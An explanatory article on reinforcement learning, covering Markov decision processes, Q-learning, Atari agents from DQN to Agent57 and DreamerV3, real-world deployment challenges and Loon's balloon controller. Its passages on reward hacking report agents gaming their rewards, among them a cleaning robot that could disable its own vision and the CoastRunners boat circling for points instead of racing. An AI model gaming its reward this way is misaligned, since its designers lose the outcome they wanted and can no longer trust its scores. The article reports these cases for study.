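# Reinforcement learning by trial and error: controlled single-agent settings and live deployments

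## How trial-and-error learning works and what a controlled setting supplies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving a numerical score for the results. A learning algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Nobody gives the program the right answer, whereas in supervised learning, the more familiar branch, a program studies examples that people have already labelled with the right answer. The idea of learning by trial and error predates computers. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described how an animal repeats responses that lead to satisfaction and drops those that lead to discomfort.

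Engineers have applied reinforcement learning to board games, video games, robots, the cooling of data centres and the training of language models. Its best-known successes come from controlled settings, meaning environments that researchers can reset, repeat and seal off, so that errors harm nobody. In a live environment, the agent's actions have lasting effects on equipment, people or other systems. The learning algorithm may be the same in both settings, but much of what it learns comes from errors, and in a live environment those errors can do lasting harm.

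### Agent, environment and reward

A driver starting a new job wants to find the shortest trip to work. The driver is the agent, the system that observes, acts and learns. The roads, traffic lights and other cars are the environment, which is everything the agent observes and acts on. In a robot, engineers usually count the motors and joints as part of the environment too, because the decision-making program cannot change them at will. At each junction, the driver is in some state, such as a particular street at ten past eight with a queue ahead, and chooses an action, such as turning left.

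The driver receives a reward, which is a single number, after each action. In this example, the reward could be minus one for every minute that passes. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, so a 25-minute trip has a return of −25. The driver's policy is the rule that links states to actions, such as turning left at the church unless the bridge is jammed. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. One trip is an episode, and waking up at home the next morning is the reset.

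Exploration means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. A driver who knows one 25-minute route can find a 20-minute one only by trying unfamiliar streets, some of which are dead ends. The simplest method, called epsilon-greedy, usually takes the action currently estimated to be best, but takes a random one with a small probability ε.

### The Markov decision process

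A Markov decision process models the trial-and-error learning problem mathematically. It has five parts: a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. If it matters to a driver that roadworks began yesterday, the state must include the roadworks. Often the agent sees only part of the state. The model is then a *partially observable* Markov decision process, which represents the agent's observation separately from the true state.

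The agent's aim is to maximise the expected discounted return:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Each further step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

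### Two ways to learn

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. After every step the algorithm corrects the estimate:

$$Q(S,A) \leftarrow Q(S,A) + \alpha\,\delta \qquad \text{where} \qquad \delta = \Big(R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(S',a')\Big) - Q(S,A)$$

The term δ measures surprise as the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, which adds the reward that just arrived to the best estimate available from the new state $S'$. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the better informed one. Suppose the driver expected 20 more minutes after turning left at the church (Q = −20). The next junction comes after 5 minutes, and the best-known way on from there is expected to take 12. The better informed estimate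 is therefore −17, and with α = 0.1 and no discounting, the old estimate moves from −20 to −19.7.

Q-learning provably finds the best policy for a finite Markov decision process if the agent keeps trying every action, including disastrous ones, in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably.

Policy-gradient methods skip the table of estimates and adjust the policy itself. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, for instance the weights of a neural network, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability it gives to action $a$ in state $s$. The basic update is

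$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G_t \, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)$$

The gradient term is the direction to change the parameters to make the action just taken more probable. The return $G_t$ scales the change, and a negative return reverses it. The algorithm usually subtracts a baseline from the return, such as the average return from that state, so that an action becomes more probable only when its return exceeds that baseline.

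Q-learning can learn from actions that another policy chose, but the basic policy gradient needs on-policy data, which is experience produced by the current version of the policy. The agent must therefore collect new experience for each round of updates.

### A language model as the agent

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, fits the same scheme. In the basic version described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the text so far is the state, the next token (a word or piece of a word) is the action, and a judge scores the finished response. The model itself serves as the policy, because it already assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training makes higher-scoring sequences more probable, usually by a policy-gradient method, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

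Agents that use tools, for example to run code or edit files, need a coarser unit of action. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a whole tool call as one action. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), the state is the entire interaction history, and the actions include replies, code edits and tool calls. The reward usually comes once, at the end. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance* writes it as a weighted sum, $R(\tau) = \sum_i \lambda_i R_i(\tau)$, where τ is the record of the whole attempt. The main component measures whether the agent completed the task, and smaller ones can cover things like style or the use of particular tools. The result is a single number for a long chain of actions, which doesn't show which tool call made the difference.

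The grader may be a second model trained on people's preferences, or a program that checks the answer. A program suits mathematics problems because their answers are right or wrong. In Brodsky's *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, an article for IBM, the engineer Matt Riemer calls such problems a "pseudo simulation environment" because a model can practise on them repeatedly.

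Tools change a language model's environment more than they change the agent. When a model only writes text, the next state is certain because it is the existing text plus one new token. When the model calls a tool, the reply comes from a file system, a database or a website, and the environment includes everything the tool can reach, much of which the agent cannot observe. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) therefore models tool use as a partially observable decision process, and keeps the setting controlled by having a small language model simulate the environment. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, also uses partially observable decision processes to distinguish the training of tool-using agents from earlier reinforcement learning on language models.

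### Ten cells beside a cliff

A standard teaching example shows how much reward an agent can lose by exploring. The agent moves on a grid four squares high, from one bottom corner to the other. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. Every ordinary move has a reward of −1. A step off the edge has a reward of −100 and returns the agent to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge and takes 13 moves, while a detour along the top row takes 17.

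Let the agent follow the edge with ε = 0.1. Nine times in ten it makes the best-known move, and one time in ten it picks one of the four directions at random. One of those four leads over the edge, so the chance of a fall is 0.1 × ¼ = 0.025 at each cell. Over ten cells that comes to

$$1 - (1 - 0.025)^{10} = 1 - 0.975^{10} \approx 0.22$$

or 22% per pass. (Random moves in the other directions change the number of cells the agent visits, so the exact figure differs a little.) In a simulator this is a nuisance. The agent goes back to the start and after a thousand passes has lost some points a couple of hundred times. A real machine with the same policy goes over the edge once and is gone. Its chance of surviving ten passes is about 8%.

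Those falls come from an agent that already knows the route, and an agent still learning it falls more often. Suppose the table of Q-values starts at zero and α is 0.5. The first fall from a given cell lowers the estimate for "down" in that cell from 0 to about −50, and the second lowers it to about −75. Each cell has its own entry, and an untried move with an estimate of zero looks better than moves that have already earned a negative reward. So the agent will step off from each of the ten cells at least once before it settles on the edge route. A neural network could generalise from one cell to its neighbours, which would prevent some of the falls, but probably not the first.

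The route the agent learns also depends on the algorithm. Because of the maximum in its formula, Q-learning values each cell as if the agent will move perfectly from then on. It therefore learns the edge route, and the agent keeps falling as long as it explores. A close relative called Sarsa replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent actually takes next, including random moves, and learns the detour. Sarsa collects more reward during training, but once exploration stops and the policy no longer changes (a frozen policy), Q-learning's route is better, taking 13 moves instead of 17. The better choice of algorithm therefore depends on whether falls during training have real consequences.

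Epsilon-greedy exploration does not account for danger. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists safe exploration, which means exploring without harmful or irrecoverable consequences, as one of five research problems on accidents.

### What a controlled setting supplies

Restarting the agent is only one of the services that the simulator performs. A good controlled setting supplies:

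- free resets, so that any failure ends with a return to a starting state;
- cheap and fast experience, from many copies that run at once and faster than real time;
- a reward that designers can write down, such as a game score;
- stable rules, so that what worked yesterday has the same odds today;
- prompt and complete observations;
- errors without victims.

Live environments often lack several of these conditions at once. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine challenges in applying research results to real systems. The list is a diagnosis by practitioners at Google Brain and DeepMind, with examples from the literature but no measurements of its own. Most of the nine challenges correspond to a missing condition.

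| Challenge of 2019 | What a controlled setting supplies instead |
|---|---|
| 1. Learning from the fixed logs of another controller | Free resets and cheap experience: the agent gathers its own data |
| 2. Learning on the real system from few samples | Cheap and fast experience, free resets |
| 3. Large, continuous sets of states and actions | Nothing: a simulator can have these too |
| 4. Safety constraints that the agent should never, or rarely, violate | Errors without victims |
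| 5. Environments that are partly hidden, changing or random | Stable rules, complete observations |
| 6. Rewards that are unspecified, have several parts or must take account of risk | A reward that designers can write down |
| 7. Operators who want explanations | Errors without victims, loosely: fewer people need reassurance |
| 8. Decisions in real time | Fast experience: the simulator's clock can speed up or wait |
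| 9. Delays in sensors, controls or rewards | Prompt observations |

The first two challenges come from having a single system that is also in use. A research group can run thousands of copies of a game, but there is often only one plant. One time step on a slow system may last from an hour to several months, and the rewards of an advertising campaign or a drug therapy may take months to appear. The agent also has to perform acceptably while it learns, so it can explore only a little, and its records cover only a small part of what could happen. Andrew Barto, who received the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, gave Brodsky the same two reasons for slow progress outside simulators: physical experience takes far longer, and an error can damage the machine.

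Where nobody may experiment on the system, offline learning remains, which means learning from recorded data without taking new actions. The data usually come from the controller or the people who ran the system before. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe a cycle in which the first policy learns from those old logs, then runs and produces the logs for the second, and so on. The owners have to let that first policy run, and before they do they will want to know how well it is likely to perform. Estimating this from data that another policy or person produced is off-policy evaluation. The simplest method, importance sampling, multiplies the return of each recorded episode by a weight,

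$$\rho = \prod_t \frac{\pi(A_t \mid S_t)}{b(A_t \mid S_t)}$$

where $b$ is the policy behind the records and $\pi$ is the new one. Say the old controller chose between two actions by the toss of a coin, and the new policy always takes the first. Over ten decisions, about one record in 1,024 matches the new policy throughout. That record counts 1,024-fold and all the others count for nothing. Estimates grow shakier as the two policies move apart, and for an action that the old controller never took the logs hold no direct evidence at all.

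Logs are also a poor guide to safety because they contain few violations, since the previous operators mostly avoided trouble. Operators tend to assume safety limits without specifying them, which makes constrained learning harder because it needs explicit limits alongside the reward.

A live system may change in ways the agent cannot observe. Bearings wear, pipes clog, and a recommender system cannot observe its users' state of mind. To the agent, a hidden change, such as a pump's gradual loss of efficiency, looks like a change in the system's rules. Feedback can also be late, since it may take weeks to learn whether a recommendation was good. The agent must also respond in real time, within milliseconds for a recommender and minutes for a building's cooling controller, so it cannot generate data faster than the system runs or pause to compute for longer.

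Of the six conditions, a simulator guarantees a reward that designers can write down the least. A game comes with a score, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that the owners of a real system are often unsure what they want to optimise, and that training on one metric reveals others that also needed protecting. Average performance is also misleading, because a factory needs a controller that works on every robot.

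A precisely defined reward can still fail to capture what the designers want. Reward hacking is scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward when it detects no mess, and that could collect the reward by disabling its own vision. *Social Impact*, a textbook section on reinforcement learning, adds a robot that makes messes in order to clean them up, and a delivery robot that puts all the mail in the garbage so that none remains undelivered. Reward hacking can also happen in a simulator, but there the designers can find the fault, rewrite the reward and start again without losing any real mail.

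Researchers can also remove the conditions on purpose. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues proposed a test case using a simulated humanoid, which already had a large, continuous set of states and actions. They added limits on joint angles and contact forces, frictions and masses that vary between episodes, a second reward for saving energy, and artificial delays in the controls. They left explainability to human judges. Nobody gets hurt when the humanoid falls, however many of the other conditions are missing, so the simulation can reproduce the technical side of a live environment but not the stakes. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues later tested in simulation how the individual challenges affect learning algorithms, in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020).

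## Video games: what a single agent has learned under full control

Old video games are close to an ideal controlled setting. A game has a built-in score, restarts whenever a program tells it to, and runs many times faster on a modern computer than on the original console. In 2013 Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced the Arcade Learning Environment, software that runs games written for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, and passes the screen and the score to a learning program. The environment became the most widely used test of reinforcement learning from images.

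### The deep Q-network, step by step

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a DeepMind agent that learned seven Atari games from only the picture and the score. It used Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table of estimates. A table would need an entry for every possible screen, and the agent would hardly ever see the same screen twice. A network can give similar estimates for similar screens.

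One round of learning went like this:

1. The emulator (the program that imitates the console) draws a colour picture of 210 × 160 pixels. The agent's software turns it grey, cuts it down to 84 × 84 and stacks it with the three pictures before it, because a single still does not show which way a ball is moving.
2. The network takes in the stack and puts out one number for each available joystick action, of which a game has between 4 and 18. Each number is an estimate of Q, the return to expect after that action.
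3. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, or a random one with probability ε. At the start every action is random. Over the first million frames ε falls to 0.1, and it stays there.
4. The emulator repeats the action for four frames and reports the change in score. The software records any gain as +1 and any loss as −1, so that one learning rate suits every game.
5. The whole step (screens, action, reward, next screens) goes into a replay memory, which holds the last million frames.
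6. The algorithm draws 32 stored steps at random and adjusts the network's weights so that each old estimate moves toward a better informed one.

A network, unlike a table, has trouble learning from frames in the order they arrive, because successive frames are nearly identical and the current policy decides which frames come next. If the move the agent currently rates best is to the left, it soon sees little except the left side of the screen, and the network can get stuck there. To deal with this, the algorithm draws steps at random from the replay memory, which mixes old and new experience and lets it use each step several times. This works because Q-learning can learn from actions that an earlier policy chose. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that performance deteriorated severely when DeepMind's researchers switched the replay memory off.

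The results on the seven games were uneven. The human scores in the table come from an expert player after about two hours of playing each game. The last column is calculated from the other three, on a scale where random play is 0% and the human score is 100%.

| Game | Random play | Deep Q-network | Human | Network on the human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
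| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

Mnih and colleagues attributed the three worst results to the need for long-term strategies. They had trained on 10 million frames per game, with the same settings for every game except Space Invaders. The lasers in that game blink, and an agent that looked at every fourth frame never saw them, so the researchers had it look at every third.

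### Forty-nine games and 38 days of play

Two years later the same group published a larger test in the journal *Nature*. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, added a second copy of the network, known as the target network. In the first version the network supplied both the old estimate and the better informed one. An update that raised the estimate for one screen usually raised it for the next, very similar screen as well, so the target moved away as the estimate approached it. The new version computes the target from an older copy of the weights, θ⁻, which stays fixed for many updates before the algorithm refreshes it. Training minimises

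$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

which is the surprise term of ordinary Q-learning, squared and averaged over draws from the replay memory. The discount factor γ was 0.99.

The researchers trained a separate network for each of 49 games, using the same design and settings. A professional games tester practised each game for about two hours, then played about 20 episodes of up to five minutes, with the sound off and no saving or pausing. Each network played 30 episodes of the same length, with 5% of its actions chosen at random. The networks scored more than 75% of the tester's level on 29 of the 49 games and beat the best earlier learning methods on 43. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the network learned to dig a tunnel at one side so that the ball bounced behind the wall. Relative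 to the tester, the networks did worst on Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, keys and long detours.

Each network trained on 50 million frames, about 38 days of continuous play and more than 450 times the tester's two hours. This count includes only the frames on which the agent chose an action, which is one in four. The agent began by pressing buttons at random and continued to do so a tenth of the time, but its mistakes harmed no one. The algorithm also received the number of remaining lives from the emulator and treated each lost life as the end of an episode. The agent therefore got a clear signal of failure thousands of times and could keep playing after each one.

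### The last six games

By 2019 the best agents beat the human benchmark on just over 50 of the 57 games in the standard Atari set, but often learned almost nothing on the rest. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, traced these failures to rewards that come late and rewards that are hard to find. In Skiing, the only reward arrives at the end of the run, with a five-second penalty for every missed gate, so the agent can't easily tell which turns were mistakes. In Montezuma's Revenge and a few other games, the player may need hundreds of correct actions before the first point, a sequence that epsilon-greedy exploration almost never produces by chance.

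Agent57, another DeepMind system, pays the agent for novelty. It adds to the game's reward an internal one,

$$r_t = r^{\text{game}}_t + \beta \, r^{\text{novelty}}_t$$

where the second term is high for a screen unlike those seen earlier in the episode, and higher still if the screen is rare over the whole of training. The weight β sets how much novelty counts. Agent57 learns 32 policies at once, each with its own pair of β and discount factor. Some of them mostly explore, and others mostly collect points. Before each episode, a simple selection algorithm picks the pair that has recently earned the most points in the game itself, with some random picks. The discount factors run from 0.99 to 0.9999, which stretches the horizon from roughly 100 steps to roughly 10,000, and Skiing needs the long end.

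A reward for novelty can conflict with the task. In a small test from the Agent57 paper, an agent looks for a coin in an empty 15 × 15-square room, and the episode ends when it steps on the coin. The policy that earns the most novelty reward avoids the coin and visits every other square. As the novelty reward grew, a single network had trouble representing both this policy and the coin-seeking one, so Agent57 uses one network for the novelty reward and another for the task reward.

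Agent57 was the first agent to pass the human benchmark on all 57 games. It did so within 5 billion frames on 51 of them, but Skiing took 78 billion, or about 41 years of play at the Atari console's 60 frames a second. A successor, MEME, needed much less experience in some games. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that MEME scored about 862,000 points in Asterix after 200 million frames, while Agent57 scored about 763,000 after 90 billion. In Alien, however, MEME had about 84,000 points after a billion frames, a third of Agent57's score at the end of its much longer training.

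### Practising inside a learned model

The agents described so far learn which actions earn reward, but not how the game works. An agent can instead learn a model of the game, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and try out actions in it. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which combines such a model with the look-ahead search of AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier board-game program. MuZero turns the current screen into an internal state, then predicts, several moves ahead, which actions look promising and how much reward they would earn. It doesn't need the rules of the game, because it learns whatever regularities make its planning accurate.

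MuZero's average score on Atari games was very high, but it did poorly on some of them. In the comparison by Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, its mean score was 5,662% of the human benchmark, against 4,766% for Agent57. It passed the benchmark on 51 games and reached 27,469% in Beam Rider, but did no better than random play in Venture.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, moved nearly all of the agent's practice into a learned world model. Their agent, DreamerV3, has three networks. The world model compresses each picture into a compact code and predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return. While the agent plays the real game, the world model learns from recorded play, and the actor and critic practise on imagined sequences of 16 steps that start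 from recorded moments. The critic's estimate stands in for the rewards after the sixteenth step. In the real game, DreamerV3 follows the actor and, unlike MuZero, does not search ahead.

DreamerV3 outscored MuZero on Atari with 200 million frames per game, using a fraction of the computing power. Each DreamerV3 agent trained on a single graphics processor (GPU), with the same settings for more than 150 tasks, from Atari to simulated robots. On a set of three-dimensional mazes and puzzles, DreamerV3 did better with 100 million frames than two earlier large-scale agents had done with a billion.

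DreamerV3's best-known result came in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build tools in a world that the computer generates anew for each episode. A diamond is the last in a chain of 12 items: wooden tools mine stone, stone tools mine iron, and only an iron pickaxe can mine diamond. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes to get one. OpenAI's earlier agent, VPT, found diamonds after learning from contractors' recorded play, using 720 GPUs for nine days. DreamerV3 learned without human examples, using one GPU for nine days. Every DreamerV3 agent that Hafner and colleagues trained on the task found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of game time.

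The researchers made the game a little easier. Breaking a block in Minecraft normally means holding a key down for a while, which is hard for a policy that picks each action partly at random, so they used a setting from earlier work that removes this difficulty. This is reasonable in a study of long-term planning, but nobody can change a real machine's response time just to make the task easier for the agent.

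*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, a newer version that learns offline, without playing the game. It is the first agent to obtain diamonds purely from recorded data. Its world model learns mostly from videos with no record of the keys pressed, and needs only a small amount of video with the actions attached. The agent then practises inside the model. The model is still far from a full copy of the game, because it has a short memory and is imprecise about what the player is carrying. The recordings probably contain many more mistakes than the logs of a well-run factory, because even bad players can play the game for a long time.

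In every agent described so far, people wrote the learning rule, the formula that turns experience into changes in the network. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind used a second network to supply the rule instead. Many agents learned many games with this rule, and the researchers adjusted the second network to raise the agents' scores. The resulting rule beat all existing hand-written rules on the Atari games, and several leading algorithms on tests that were not used during the search. The search depends on a controlled setting even more than the agents do, because many agents have to learn, often badly, to test whether a rule is good.

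Research has spread well beyond games. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 2,000 publications on training environments and found that the field is splitting into two branches, one built around large language models and the other around generalisation within particular domains.

### How good is "better than human"?

Atari agents are superhuman compared with the average player, but not with the best players. The human benchmark in these studies is low, mostly one person's score after two hours. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares agents with world records instead. On the usual scale, where the tester's score is 100%, the human world records average 123,000%, while a strong recent agent called LBC averages 11,236%. On a scale where the record in each game is 100%, LBC averages about 77%, and no agent had yet reached 80%.

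Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, examined what trained agents had learned by testing them on slightly altered games, mostly made easier. They changed values in the emulated console's memory while the game ran. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, all the cars stand still. In a version of Kangaroo, the monkeys and falling coconuts are gone. In a version of Space Invaders, the player's shields sit one or three pixels further right.

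In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its position reveals the ball's height. Earlier work found that agents learn to watch this paddle. Software that marks the important parts of the picture highlights the ball and both paddles, which makes the agent look as if it understands the game. But the agent plays worse when the opponent stands still after hitting the ball.

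The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games. They were compared with about 130 people, not selected for expertise, who each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 altered games, usually steeply. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. IMPALA, the most robust of the ordinary deep-learning agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15, and the other ordinary agents did worse. Agents that first convert the picture into a list of objects handled new colours, but their scores still fell heavily after most rule changes.

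The comparison has two weaknesses. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 versions partly because most agents had done badly on them, so the share of failures is weak evidence about altered games in general. The people could also learn during their 15 minutes, while the agents played with frozen policies. This second weakness matters less than it seems to, because many owners of real equipment would want to install a frozen policy, and an agent that can't get its chicken across an empty road hasn't learned to avoid cars. IMPALA still averaged above the human benchmark across the altered games, so an agent can drop far from a very high score and still play well.

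Strategies that rely on quirks of the emulator predate the deep Q-network. An earlier evolutionary method replayed the same game from the same start until it found a fixed sequence of moves that exploited a design flaw. Newer tests make the emulator ignore the agent's choice and repeat the previous action with some probability, typically 25%, which disrupts any memorised sequence.

### Taking the conditions away

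Dulac-Arnold and colleagues measured how much worse an agent learns when its training conditions get worse, whereas altered games test a finished policy. They changed one condition at a time in four simulated tasks, which were swinging up a pole on a cart and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid body. Two of the strongest algorithms of the time, D4PG and DMPO, were trained on each task for 30,000 episodes, with five runs per setting. The final version of the paper appeared in the *Machine Learning Journal* in 2021.

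A buffer delayed the agent's actions or observations by up to 20 time steps, or its rewards by up to 100. Delaying actions or observations quickly lowered the final score. Delaying rewards did little harm until the delay approached 100 steps, except for the humanoid. An agent can still work out what earned a late reward, but late observations make it act on outdated information.

**Noise and faults.** Random errors in the sensors and motors lowered scores, as did sensors that froze at one value or dropped out. At low levels, dropped signals lowered scores more than frozen ones. Extra, meaningless readings had little effect because the agents learned to ignore them.

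A D4PG policy trained under normal conditions failed completely in many cases when the researchers changed properties such as the length of the pole or the friction of the ground, much as the Atari agents had. Training on a body that varied from episode to episode was possible but slower, and wider variation slowed it further.

**Limited data.** To measure how much return would be lost while an agent learned on a live system, the team added up its losses before it reached its final level. DMPO lost almost ten times as much as D4PG. In another test, the agents could not act and had only logs of 100 to 20,000 episodes, depending on the task, from policies about three-quarters as good as the best. D4PG learned nothing useful from them. An algorithm designed for logs, which imitates the successful recorded actions, did decently with the two-legged and four-legged walkers but failed on the cart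 and the humanoid. Larger logs made little difference.

**Constraints.** The cart had limits on its position, its acceleration and the speed of the pole near the top. The agents in the first experiment took no account of the limits, and the researchers only counted violations. These rose as the limits tightened and were most frequent while the cart swung back and forth. In a second experiment the reward became

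$$r = (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{limits}}$$

where the last term counts the limits respected at that moment. A higher α soon reduced violations, but too high a value ruined performance on the task. No experiment enforced a limit during training, so the results can't tell an owner whether an agent could learn the task without breaking anything.

The most striking numbers come from a test that combined most of the disturbances. Its easy level had actions and observations three steps late, rewards ten steps late, mild noise, a 1% chance of a sensor fault, ten meaningless extra readings and, except for the humanoid, small changes to the body. An agent could handle any one of these almost perfectly. D4PG's average scores, out of about 1,000, were:

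| Task | No disturbance | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged walker | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

DMPO did no better under the easy disturbances, and its humanoid score fell from 788 to 1. Neither algorithm had special protection against delay or faults, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues offered the scores as a starting point for better methods. Still, a score from a simulator without disturbances seems to be very weak evidence of how an agent will learn on equipment with several of these problems at once.

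### The boat that never finished

Reward hacking also occurs in games. In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother trying to reach her joey. Blüml and colleagues note that agents prioritize fighting monkeys over rescuing the joey, because punches also score points.

The most famous case is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). Players understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course rather than for progress. The researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with a good race. The agent found a lagoon off the main route where three targets kept reappearing, and it drove in circles, timing its turns to hit each target as it reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed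 other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but it still scored on average about 20% more than human players.

The learning algorithm had worked properly, and the mistake was in the choice of reward. It did no harm because the burning boat and the boats it rammed existed only inside the program. The agent could only operate the game's controls, unlike a software agent with access to other people's computers. Nobody depended on the policy, either.

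## Balloons and fusion plasma: learning in a simulator, then acting with learning switched off

An agent can do all of its trial and error in a simulator, then control real equipment with a fixed policy that no longer learns. Its mistakes in training use up only computing time. The policy can still make mistakes on the real equipment, especially where the simulator differs from it. Two systems described in *Nature* worked this way. One steered balloons through the stratosphere, and the other shaped the plasma in a fusion experiment.

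### Steering a balloon by going up and down

Loon, a sister company of Google, flew balloons at an altitude of about 20 km to serve as cell towers for places with poor coverage. The project connected hundreds of thousands of people, according to *Loon Library* (Alexander, Alvidrez and colleagues, 2021), but it never became commercially viable and closed in 2021.

The balloons had no engines. Winds blow in different directions at different altitudes, so a balloon could travel only by rising or sinking into a wind going the right way. According to the documentation of the Balloon Learning Environment, a public simulator from Google, a pump pushes air into the balloon as ballast to make it sink, and releasing the air makes it rise. Pumping takes a lot of power, while releasing air takes almost none. Solar panels supply the power by day, and at night the pump shares a battery with the communications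 equipment.

The task, called station-keeping, was to keep a balloon within 50 km of a point on the ground. Every few minutes the controller chose whether the balloon should go up, go down or stay at the same altitude. In *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Loon's chief technology officer, Candido (2020), estimated that there were about $3^{960}$ possible decision sequences, which corresponds to one decision every three minutes for two days.

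The controller also had to work with incomplete and often inaccurate information, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process. A balloon measures the wind only at its current and recent positions and depends on forecasts for the wind elsewhere. The U.S. Naval Research Laboratory's *RLHAB*, another balloon simulator, comes with a warning that forecasts often have large errors in wind direction, occasionally up to 180 degrees.

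Loon already had a good controller, StationSeeker, which engineers had tuned by hand over many years. The learned policy had to beat it.

### Simulated winds and the reward

Researchers at Loon and Google's AI group in Montreal modified historical data from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts to create a large number of wind scenarios for training, as *How to Drive a Balloon* describes. They then added random noise to wind speeds and directions, according to Axios' *A new AI can pilot balloons in the stratosphere* (2020). The noise matters because an agent trained in a simulator where every forecast comes true would learn to rely on forecasts completely.

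The public simulator has a simple form of the same feature. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the true wind at any place, altitude and moment as the forecast plus a noise term. The balloon drifts with the true wind, but the agent sees only the forecast and the wind at its own position. These are combined using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates values between measured points and the uncertainty of each estimate. The policy therefore receives a wind estimate and its uncertainty at each altitude.

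The reward was highest within 50 km of the station. Beyond that distance it dropped and then halved with every further 100 km, so a balloon that had drifted far away still earned slightly more by moving back. Another term discouraged heavy power use.

The learning algorithm was based on the deep Q-network, but it predicts a distribution of possible returns for each action instead of only the average. It learned from tens of millions of simulated flight hours, and building a controller took a few weeks. A separate safety layer could override the trained network's commands to the balloon. In the public simulator, for example, this layer blocks the pump when the battery falls below 2.5% and allows it to run again once the charge rises above 5%.

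In simulation, the learned controller kept balloons within 50 km of the station 55.1% of the time, compared with 40.5% for StationSeeker. The trade publication AI Business quotes the researchers as saying this difference amounts to 3.5 extra hours a day near the station.

### Over Peru and the Pacific

The learned controller first flew a real balloon above Peru in July 2019, while StationSeeker flew another nearby. Both ran without human intervention, and the learned controller kept its balloon closer to a measuring device on the ground throughout the test. One balloon per controller is weak evidence, since balloons a short distance apart can meet different winds, but the flight showed that the policy could work outside the simulator.

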